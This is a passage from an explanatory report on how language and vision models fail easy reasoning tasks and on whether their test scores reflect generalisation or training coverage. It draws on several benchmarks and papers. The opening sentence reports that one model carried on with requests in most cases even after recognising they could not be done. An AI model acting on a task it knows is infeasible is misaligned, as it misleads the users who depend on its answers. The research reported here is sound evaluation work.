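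Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, went ahead in 86% of cases even after recognising the problem. That figure excludes cases where the model recognised the problem and declined. Including them lowers it to at most 62%.

### Twenty kinds of easy question

To find out which unstated conditions cause the most trouble, Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, wrote 100 questions in 20 categories, with five in each. Some resemble the car-wash question, such as whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when a boat needs repairs. Others require a model to notice that someone can't search the web with a broken internet connection, or that a remark is sarcastic. (SimpleBench, an older test of easy-sounding questions, uses broader categories.)

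Tang tested six models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did best, at 80.3%, while the much older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The average was 40% in the two hardest categories. One covered situations where an object has to be present, as in the car-wash question. The other covered what someone could see from a particular place, a verbal counterpart to the questions about what is hidden in a scene.

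Extended reasoning raised the overall scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by about three points each, but the effect varied widely by category. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 33 points on questions about what a speaker really means but lost 20 on questions about the exact scope of a word. GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on everyday physics. Tang suggests that further reasoning sometimes leads models to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one.

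This may happen, but the category scores are too uncertain to show it. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the published totals show only 300 answers per model, or three runs for each of the 100 questions. Each category score is therefore based on 15 answers to five questions, so a 20-point drop means three more wrong answers.

There is also no formal human baseline, although Tang meant the questions to be trivially easy for people. Every model failed the same three questions in every run. Asking people those questions would help show whether the models share a blind spot or the expected answers are debatable.

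### How a model can be right by default

A model that always answered "drive" to "walk or drive?" would get full marks on the car-wash question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used paired tests to detect such models. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash doesn't need to bring the car, so walking the 50 metres is the sensible choice.

The researchers first studied seven open models, whose internal probabilities they could read directly. They scored each question by taking the logarithm of the probability that the model answers "walk" and subtracting the logarithm of the probability that it answers "drive". A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely, a positive score means "walk" is more likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "walk" over "drive" by about 2.7. The researchers then plotted the score against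 trip length, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, to produce a distance curve.

For a trip to a coffee shop, the curve should start above zero and fall, since people walk to nearby shops and drive to distant ones. For the car wash, the right answer is to drive, whatever the distance. Li and colleagues argue that if the need for the car determined the answer, the curve would be flat and always below zero.

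None of the models had a flat curve. Each model's car wash curve had much the same shape as its coffee shop curve, but was lower. The need for the car shifted the models towards driving, but a short enough distance outweighed that need in six of the seven.

For example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance, which still made walking over 100 times as likely as driving. It started to favour driving to the car wash only at 2 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. At 10 metres, it scored 0.9 for the coffee shop and −2.1 for the car wash. The need for the car lowered its score by 3 points, less than the 3.5 points for Qwen3-32B, so it was right because it started with little preference for walking.

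GPT-OSS-120B's success also depended on how the researchers asked the question. In Wunderlich's trial, where models had to give a reason with their choice, it recommended driving in only one of ten runs.

However, a curve that slopes but stays below zero is also compatible with applying the condition. Someone who knows the car has to be there could still be surer about driving when the car wash is 50 kilometres away, because the distance is a second reason to drive. The stronger evidence against GPT-OSS-120B is how little the condition changed its score. The models also had no chance to reason before choosing a word, so the scores may understate what they can do with more time.

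### Asking both versions

Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so Li and colleagues also wrote questions that any model could answer. Their Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) has 500 prompts, built around five kinds of unstated condition:

- an object has to be present, like the car at the car wash
- a method has to be capable of the job, which rules out carrying a sofa on foot
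- a precondition has to hold, such as having working tyres before driving
- a business has to offer the service
- a necessary step or opening time has to be met

When an unstated condition applied, 14 models answered 84.2% of the questions correctly on average. They scored lowest, at 61.5%, when the condition was that an object had to be present, and between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other four kinds of condition. They did better when the misleading cue was weaker, for instance when a car wash was 2 miles away instead of 50 metres.

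HOB includes versions with the condition removed, but their length differs from the originals by about ten words on average, so a change in the answer might not be due to the condition. The researchers therefore wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios with closely matched versions. In one scenario, the only change is that a lamp replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry. For each version, at least four of five human raters had to agree on the better action, and removing the condition had to reverse their choice. Ten models then chose between two actions, seven times for each version.

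Each scenario has one action that meets the condition, such as driving, and a tempting alternative, such as walking. Let p_A be the share of answers that give the first action when the condition applies, and p_R the share that give it when the condition is removed. Selectivity is the difference, S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always chooses driving has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is zero. A model that always chooses walking or picks at random also has a selectivity of zero. Only a model that always switches correctly scores 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. It never missed a condition that applied, but in 18% of its answers to the other versions it chose as if the condition still applied. The human raters scored 0.87.

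The table shows p_A, p_R and selectivity for each model. The last column gives p_A for just the 16 scenarios in which an object has to be present.

| | Condition applies (p_A) | Condition removed (p_R) | Selectivity | p_A when an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
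| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the human raters, but the human score is well within the model's margin of error (0.82 to 0.92). The human score is also biased upward, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

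On a test with only the versions where the condition applies, a model's accuracy would be p_A. For Claude Opus 4.6, p_A is 1.00, but its average accuracy over both versions, (1 + S) / 2, is 0.91. p_A overstates this average whenever a model applies absent conditions more often than it misses real ones, as all ten models did. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on p_A but fourth on selectivity.

Conditions that require an object to be present were again the hardest. Across all models, 73% of answers met them, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of condition. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met these conditions every time, while GPT-5.4 missed them in more than half of its answers.

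The strongest models' usual mistake on CORE-100 was therefore the opposite of the car-wash error. This mistake is often less harmful, since driving somewhere within walking distance wastes a little fuel, while walking to the car wash leaves the car unwashed. But it suggests that some of a model's right answers come from a general preference for the more cautious action.

High selectivity on CORE-100 doesn't guarantee that a model will detect a condition in other settings. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity but passed only 14.4% of the requests in SaliTrap. Wu and colleagues had selected those requests for their difficulty, which explains part of the contrast. CORE-100 also gives the model the workable option, while in ordinary conversation a model may have to come up with it unaided, as with the person who asks about glare on a laptop screen without mentioning the mug.

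### Whether better instructions help

Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to first check whether a task is feasible substantially raised scores on SaliTrap. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so an instruction that made models more likely to reject any request would also have raised their scores.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by testing instructions on both versions of each CORE-100 scenario. They told four models to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction showed a gain in selectivity that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek R1 gained 0.04 when told to break the goal down.

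A fourth instruction was for models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. It cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. The model met real conditions about as often as before, but much more often applied conditions that were absent.

Listing conditions had looked more promising on HOB. The share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten runs rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on the questions where a condition applied, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall score rose because the model did much better on questions where the condition had been removed. GPT-5.4's result is harder to explain, because it improved by more than 10 points on both kinds of HOB question but its selectivity on CORE-100 fell slightly.

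The answer format may have made the instructions less effective on CORE-100. Models had to give their choice on the first line, so a model that did no reasoning beforehand could list the conditions only after choosing. Jo's second study suggests that this order can spoil an otherwise useful instruction. These instructions did little in this format, but other instructions or formats might work better.

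Stating the condition in the question helped the weaker models more. When the questions included facts such as the couch being too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant remark of similar length, such as the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. These models can evidently act on many of the conditions once someone mentions them. In Jo's first study, facts about the car's location had helped much less, perhaps because the model still had to work out why the location mattered.

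Automatic graders can make the same mistake as the models they grade. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a grader and told it which condition each scenario tested. In scenarios where that condition had been removed, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it graded every answer correctly.

### Whether these are trick questions

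Some people blame the car-wash question instead of the models. In IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky says such challenges test whether a model can work out what a user intends. Asking "Should I walk or drive?" usually implies that either is possible. A model could reasonably take this as a hint that the car is already at the car wash or that the trip has some other purpose. More than a quarter of the people in the Rapidata survey chose walking, so the question misleads some people too.

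This objection is weaker against CORE-100. When a condition applied, 96.5% of human ratings favoured the action that met it, so few raters found those questions misleading. The two versions of each scenario also share nearly all their wording. If a phrase wrongly implied that both actions would work, it would do so in both versions and could not explain why people switched their answers more reliably than most models.

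Unstated conditions also matter in professional work. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a test problem in which a historian has a letter dated October 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it mentions. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, which the United States did not introduce until 1963. A good answer would say that the meeting probably never took place instead of naming a building.

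Another IBM scientist, Chris Hay, told IBM Think that the models that fail are usually small or have their reasoning switched off. This has some support, since Patel and colleagues found that models without a reasoning step mostly ranked lowest on their test, which relies on widely accessible knowledge. But extended reasoning added only about three points in Tang's results, so it doesn't reliably solve the problem.

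Danilevsky also said that models had since learned the viral example. If so, a correct answer to it would no longer reveal much about their reasoning. But in a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models still recommended walking. None of these tests includes a model released in autumn 2026, so their scores are not estimates for the newest systems.

### What would show that a model applies the condition

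Even high selectivity can result from word associations. Text about couches probably mentions vans more often than text about lamps does, so a model might switch its answer for that reason, as with the hungry dog and the bouncing ball in the Winograd schemas. A harder pair would keep the same objects and change only how they relate.

One of Tang's questions, which asks whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street, could serve as half of such a pair. In the other half, the person would be collecting the car, so the right answer would change from driving to walking even though the car and agency are the same. The researchers would need many such pairs, all newly written, for the same reason that others reword published mathematics problems. They should also ask each question several times to separate dependable answers from lucky ones.

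The distance should vary as well. A model that applies the condition would recommend driving to have a car washed whether the car wash is 20 metres or 20 kilometres away. Its advice on buying a gift card there should change from walking to driving as the distance grows. Some versions should also omit the list of options, so that the model has to generate the workable action itself.

As with the question about glare, researchers would have to ask the model about the missing fact directly to learn why it failed. They should do this after every failure, even when the model never mentioned the problem. If the model didn't know the fact, better instructions alone would be unlikely to help.

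If a model kept its selectivity close to 1 on all these versions, a preference for driving, word associations or memory of a viral question could not easily explain the result. Its selectivity would also have to stay high on conditions that require an object to be present, because an average over all conditions can hide the mistake that started the discussion.

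## Performance on inputs unlike the training data

It is usually unclear whether a high score comes from generalisation or from coverage, meaning that the training data included the same or similar cases. A model that gives sound advice about a car wash may have worked out that the car has to be there, or it may have seen the question in training. Similarly, a model that recognises an upside-down mug among cables may have learned something about mugs that holds in any position, or its training pictures may have included plenty of upside-down mugs. Only generalisation will help it with kinds of pictures that nobody thought to collect.

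### Early tests with unfamiliar pictures

When most image classifiers were trained on ImageNet, researchers could easily find pictures unlike the training data. ObjectNet, released in 2019, shows household objects in odd positions, from odd angles and in rooms where they don't belong. The ObjectNet paper reported that accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points compared with standard tests. ImageNet-C, from the same year, adds noise, blur, simulated weather or digital artefacts to ImageNet test pictures at five levels of severity.

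A network can improve on a test of unfamiliar inputs without generalising. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to make networks more robust by training them on artificially altered pictures. Later work found that these methods raised ImageNet-C scores only because the alterations resembled those in the test.

### Accuracy on the line

A model's accuracy on unfamiliar data can often be predicted from its accuracy on familiar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) plotted many models' accuracy on shifted, or out-of-distribution, data against their accuracy on ordinary test data, and the points fell close to a line. This held for variants of ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, and across different architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. The relationship was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for classifying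 tissue samples.

So a model that improves on ordinary data will usually improve on shifted data too. But it can lie exactly on the line and still lose 30 points when the data change. To find models that cope better than expected, researchers calculate effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from ordinary data

Suppose the line predicts that a model scoring 75% on ordinary data will score 45% on shifted data, and that one scoring 85% will score 60%. If Model A scores 75% on ordinary data and 60% on shifted data, its effective robustness is 60 − 45 = 15 points. If Model B scores 85% and 60%, its effective robustness is zero. Both are equally accurate on shifted data, but only Model A does better there than its accuracy on ordinary data predicts.

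The measure doesn't show why a model lies above the line. Researchers usually fit the line to models trained on one dataset, such as ImageNet. If Model A was trained on a different dataset that contained many pictures like the "shifted" ones, its 15 points could come entirely from its familiarity with such pictures.

### The dispute over CLIP

This problem became important with CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on captioned images. CLIP did much better on the older tests than networks trained on ImageNet. One explanation was that its data was diverse, and a network that learns from photographs, drawings and advertisements of mugs has to find what they have in common. The other was that the web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so CLIP had already learned from images like those in the tests.

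OpenAI did not release CLIP's training images, so outsiders study LAION, a public collection of web images, instead. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C and easily found similar images.

In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how much CLIP benefits from training images that resemble the test images. They removed the closest matches from the LAION dataset until the remaining images were no more similar to the tests than ImageNet is, then trained CLIP on what was left. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches alone could not explain CLIP's lead over models trained on ImageNet. In a follow-up, the same group controlled for whole styles, such as drawings as opposed to photographs, and found that training examples in the style of the test accounted for a significant part of CLIP's performance. Diverse data therefore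 seemed to produce some generalisation, but less than the original scores suggested.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues tried to make the test fair again by inventing six distortions that would be rare even in a web-sized collection of images. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The other four shift and recolour strips of the picture, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers, or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The task is to assign each distorted picture to one of 16 categories, such as "bird" or "chair".

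As part of its evidence that these distortions are unfamiliar, the LAION-C paper reports that models performed worse on them than on ImageNet-C. This is weak support, because the strongest distortions were tuned until either people or a standard network did no better than chance. A comparison of image features is more convincing. On a common measure of how much two image collections differ, LAION-C was about 70 units from LAION, while ImageNet-C was about 40.

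To check that the task was possible, the researchers took a large network trained on LAION and trained it further on over 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. The table gives its accuracy before and after.

| Distortion | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Shifted strips | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard brightness | 88.2 | 97.8 |
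| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The network averaged 57% before this extra training, compared with about 6% for guessing. If the distortions really were new to it, that is good evidence of generalisation. The extra training raised the average to 88%, which shows how much a score can rise just from including the distortions in the training data.

Nineteen people also took the test, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best models roughly matched the best person on the mosaic, vertical lines and shifted strips, and did far better on the other three distortions. However, the researchers picked the best of their 58 models separately for each condition, so a single model may not have matched people in all of them. The models' errors overlapped only modestly with people's. Li and colleagues suspect that models rely partly on the background, which would help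 them identify an object hidden under stickers but is itself a shortcut.

### Familiar things with one change

Some researchers test models on clear, undistorted pictures in which one fact about a familiar subject has been changed, such as how many legs a dog has. A model that counts the legs should be unaffected, while one that recognises a dog and recalls that dogs have four legs will be wrong.

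*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of early 2025 on pictures of altered animals, logos, flags, chess sets, game boards and optical illusions, and of grids with one odd cell. The models correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the main test, they averaged 17%, and about three quarters of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. When an animal had an extra leg, they were right only 2% of the time. GPT-5, which came out later, averaged 31%, scoring 85% on chess pieces but only 5% on legs.

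People who had limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, and could count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds with the picture.

The models also tended to miss the same questions repeatedly. Two models answered every question five times and were right on 18% of attempts, but they got at least one of the five attempts right on only 27% of the questions. These repeated errors are better explained by a shortcut than by an ability that the models use unreliably.

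A model that answers wrongly may still contain the information needed for the right answer. In a small open model, a linear probe on the image encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The full model was right only 50% of the time, because it almost always answered "four". An image generator had added the fifth legs, so the probe may have partly detected traces of editing. The full model was also right only 66% of the time on plain drawings of four or five rectangles, which have no familiar answer, so poor counting was part of the problem.

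Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, found the same pattern in newer models. They made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears, and asked 16 models to choose the right count from four options. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. The models answered with reasoning switched off, so these scores may understate their abilities. Majority votes among 25 people were right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones, but majority voting hides individual mistakes.

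Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual count for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. A model that fills in the usual parts would often be right about a mug whose handle is hidden behind a laptop, but wrong if the handle had broken off.

Recognising the subject explains only some of these errors. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by just 4 points. Vo and colleagues found a larger gain, from 17% to 38%, when they removed the background.

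The effect also varies by subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy on counting questions fell from 93% on original pictures to 15% on altered ones, but on industrial pictures it rose from 73% to 85%. A model's response to altered pictures of animals therefore poorly predicts how it would respond to a fault on a production line.

### Objects in unusual poses

Turning an object changes its picture but not the object itself. Ollikka and colleagues gave models the same test they had used to show how much viewing time affects people's accuracy. It used pictures of 51 kinds of object with no background and offered two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

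| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

The test was somewhat biased against the networks, because the researchers picked nearly half of the unusual poses from those that another network, EfficientNet, had gotten wrong. On the poses that EfficientNet got right, the best of the five vision networks scored 82%, still well below people's near-perfect accuracy. The artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain the errors either, since the networks did well when the objects were tilted by only 10 degrees.

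People who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds did about as badly as the networks, but they made different mistakes. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people recognised its overall structure. People struggled more with jellyfish, which can have the same outline as a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that extra viewing time lets the brain gather more evidence or pass information back and forth between its visual areas. A feedforward network does the same amount of processing on every picture.

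Broad training did not solve the problem for the vision networks. One network trained on 3.6 billion images still scored only 70% on unusual poses. Developers can easily rotate a flat picture during training, but this doesn't show what a chair looks like from below. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) concludes that developers would need to collect a very large number of new pictures.

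Gemini's near-match with people is harder to explain. It had both names available while processing the picture, so it could have checked which fitted better, as people can. Alternatively, Google may have trained it on many objects seen from odd angles. The score fits either explanation. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the test shows that by 2024 a general-purpose model could handle unusual poses, but it is little guide to how today's models differ.

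### Rewritten mathematics problems

The same question about coverage applies to language models. Many have trained on text that includes GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by taking 100 of these problems and making 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. A problem about Ana buying four mugs at £6 each might become one about Omar buying seven at £8 each. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

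In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of those models. The 50 versions of a problem are about equally hard, so they don't count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for this, the researchers found a statistically significant change in only eight models.

The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers. Once the researchers accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One small model, phi-2, had no significant drop when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it could set up the altered problems but miscalculated the answers. Only two models had a drop for which the researchers found no better explanation than copying learned patterns.

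This undermines Mirzadeh and colleagues' broad conclusion, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a model that scores 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the comparison could easily miss a drop of a few points. Eight of the 20 models had significant results, when chance alone would be expected to produce about one. All 20 models are small and old, so neither study provides much evidence about current ones.

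*GSM-SEM* (2026) tests larger models more drastically, by rewriting problems so that their meaning changes too. Accuracy fell by 1–5% for GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and three Llama models, though Grok 3's drop could be chance. The drops grew to 12–14% when the strictest filter was applied to the rewritten problems. Rewriting may also have made some problems harder, so the drops may not be due to memorisation alone. Even a 14% drop would leave a strong model with most of its accuracy, which would be surprising if the model could only recall published answers.

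### The same question in another form

Rewriting a problem can make it harder, but logically equivalent questions should be equally easy. Song and colleagues review studies in which models gave different answers to equivalent wordings. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, tested this with TableTest, a set of 4,032 generated pictures of two objects side by side on a table, such as a blender and a cupcake. They asked three small open models about left and right in eight ways.

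When asked whether one object in a picture was to the left or right of another, Llama 3.2 was right 98% of the time. When it had to complete the sentence "The [blank] is to the left of the [blank]", its accuracy fell to 26%. But it completed such sentences correctly 96% of the time when the researchers described the scene in words instead of showing the picture. It could evidently identify the relation in the picture and fill in the sentence, but it often failed when a question required both.

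These two questions need different kinds of answer, so they are not strictly equivalent. True-or-false statements about the same pictures allow a closer comparison. The three models averaged 88% accuracy on true statements and 66% on false ones. The weakest model, InstructBLIP, correctly judged 73% of the true statements and 23% of the false ones, as would happen if it usually answered "true" whatever the picture showed.

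The form of a picture can matter as much as the wording. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested models from three families on copying grids of 225 cells, each either filled or empty. The models did far worse when filled cells appeared as black squares than when they appeared as text characters. With squares, they got 60% to 73% of cells right, while calling every cell empty would have scored between 58% and 89%, depending on the grid. Models have had a great deal of practice at reading text in images, which may explain the difference. But the squares also had no lines between them, so neighbouring ones merged into larger shapes, which could have made the cells harder to tell apart.

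### New mathematical results

Despite results like these, models can do more than repeat what they have learned, as their success on unsolved mathematical problems shows. One example is the AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem that Kelly and colleagues mention. A model cannot have memorised a proof that did not yet exist, and software that checks every step will not accept a proof just because it resembles a correct one. To help prove something new, a model must be able to combine what it has learned in ways that its training data did not contain.

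This ability may not carry over to counting the legs in a photograph of a five-legged dog. A proof checker can reject thousands of failed attempts before one succeeds, but a model that answers "four legs" usually gets no such correction. The model also has a very familiar answer to fall back on for the dog, which it lacks for an unsolved problem. Unfamiliar inputs may therefore be most dangerous when they closely resemble familiar ones.

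Models can be misled by patterns in an image as well as by what they learned in training. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of shapes in each cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. Models counted the shapes in that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and more than half of their errors matched the number that would have fit the pattern. The models could not have memorised these grids, so they must have picked up the pattern from the image.

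### Testing generalisation when the training data are secret

When outsiders cannot check whether a model's training data included a test, researchers can reduce the doubt by creating a new test after the model's release. They might list 200 possible changes to ordinary pictures or questions, choose 20 at random, and only then make the test items. The developer could not have prepared for those 20 in particular, although the training data might still include something similar to a few of them.

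The individual scores on the 20 changes would be more informative than their average. A model that relies on having seen similar changes in training should score high on changes that are common in its training data and low on others that people find equally easy. A model that generalises well should score more evenly. For a fair comparison, the researchers would need to measure how hard each change is for people, giving them enough viewing time to do their best.

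They would also need to keep the original task in every comparison. For example, they could show a model the same mug upright, upside down, with two handles and with none, and ask how many handles it has. If the model answered "one" for all four, it would be relying on what mugs usually look like. If it gave several different wrong counts, the more likely cause would be poor vision or poor counting.

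Public training data allows a more direct experiment. Researchers could remove every picture of an upside-down object from a collection, train one model on what remains and another on an equally large sample of the full collection, and compare their accuracy on upside-down mugs. The first model's accuracy would show how well it generalises without examples of upside-down objects, and the difference between the two would measure how much coverage contributes. The experiment wouldn't reveal what a particular commercial model had learned from, but it would indicate how much of a high score coverage could plausibly explain.

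An independent auditor could search the commercial model's training data under a confidentiality agreement and report how many items resemble each part of the test. If accuracy stayed high on the parts with no close matches, coverage of the test by the training data would be a much less likely explanation for the model's performance. The auditor would have to search for similar meanings as well as similar wording or pixels, because a rewritten problem can have the same solution as a published one but share hardly any words with it.

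## Whether larger models, longer reasoning and tools close the gaps

If these failures are temporary, each generation of models should fail less often in these ways. Scores have risen fast, but a new model usually differs from the last in size, training data and training method, and it may also reason for longer or have better tools. A higher score alone doesn't show which of these changes helped, or whether the model would do as well on unpublished questions.

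### Everyday questions in text

The clearest case of a closing gap is SimpleBench, a set of 213 text questions about space, time, social situations and trick wording, each with six possible answers. The test's official page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, lists GPT-4o at 17.8%, barely better than guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, scored 41.7% in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in November 2025. In June 2026, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko, Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%.

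Some models now seem to have passed the human baseline of 83.7% on SimpleBench. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company, lists scores from 8 September 2026 of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are second-hand, and Tabbit marks them as unverified. In mid-November, the official SimpleBench page still listed Claude Fable as the top model, with 81.9%. That page may be out of date, because the test's author wrote in the newsletter Signal to Noise that new scores would appear first on another site, LM Council.

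The human baseline is also uncertain. Nine people answered 25 questions each, so the margin of error is about 5 points, or more if some of them were much better than others. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is therefore no evidence that it outperforms people in general. But o1-preview trailed the same nine people by 42 points, and nearly all of that gap closed within two years.

### What a picture implies

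Models have improved on pictures too, but they started further behind. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on what a scene implies but doesn't directly show. Their test, HSS, has 522 questions, 288 about images and 234 about silent videos. One asks whether two more books would fit on a shelf, and another whether the chains between a team of horses and a plough are bearing the plough's weight. Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 grades each answer against a checklist written by people. An answer has to meet every point on its checklist, although 71.5% of the questions have only one point.

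People scored 93.1%, and the best of the 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. When the researchers removed the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, which shows that the questions depend on them. The score without them might have been somewhat higher if the instructions for that run hadn't told the model not to guess.

Twenty people supplied the human answers, and the published figures imply one answer per question. With 522 answers, the margin of error is about 2 points. The choice of questions somewhat favoured people, because reviewers kept a question only if they all agreed on the answer. But clear questions should help models as well, so the selection is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

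Some of the official answers are debatable. The official answer for the bookshelf is that two more books would fit, but only if someone straightens the other books and slides them along. GPT-6 Astra's answer was that there was too little space, which could be true of the shelf as it stood.

The companies behind the test have a commercial interest in its results. Scale AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, and its partner Elorian builds AI models. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) argues that most current models lack fundamental visual skills, which the company hopes to supply. The companies have released the questions, so others can check them.

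As of 22 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on Scale Labs' leaderboard with 55.4%. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra was well within the margin of error of about 4 points on each score, and models released since may score higher than both.

The table shows how successive versions from the same maker scored on HSS, with the version number in brackets.

| Model line | Earliest | Next | Next | Latest |
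|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol (OpenAI) | 30.0 (5.6) | 31.2 (6) | – | 46.6 (6.1) |
| GPT Luna (OpenAI) | 21.6 (5.6) | – | – | 21.0 (6) |
| Claude Opus (Anthropic) | 23.5 (4.8) | 30.5 (5) | – | 44.6 (5.5) |
| Claude Fable (Anthropic) | 34.5 (5) | – | – | 40.8 (5.1) |
| Gemini Flash (Google) | 32.6 (3.5) | 31.9 (3.6) | 39.8 (3.7) | 41.6 (3.8) |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 24.5 (1.2) | – | – | 37.4 (1.3) |

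Most model lines improved, but unevenly. GPT-6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Sol then gained 15 points. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 14 points over Claude Opus 5. All these models were available when HSS came out, so they are unlikely to have trained on its questions. Their makers may have used similar questions, but the gains are fairly good evidence of a broader improvement.

### The effect of size alone

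To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to compare models that one developer built in much the same way. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison using 388 visual puzzles that require little language, such as tracing a line through a tangle, finding two identical figures or counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults answered every question and averaged 94.1%. In the first results, from January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

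Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the average three-year-old but about 20 points below the six-year-olds, and most of the other models scored below the three-year-olds. These results don't quite support the claim in the paper's abstract that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly.

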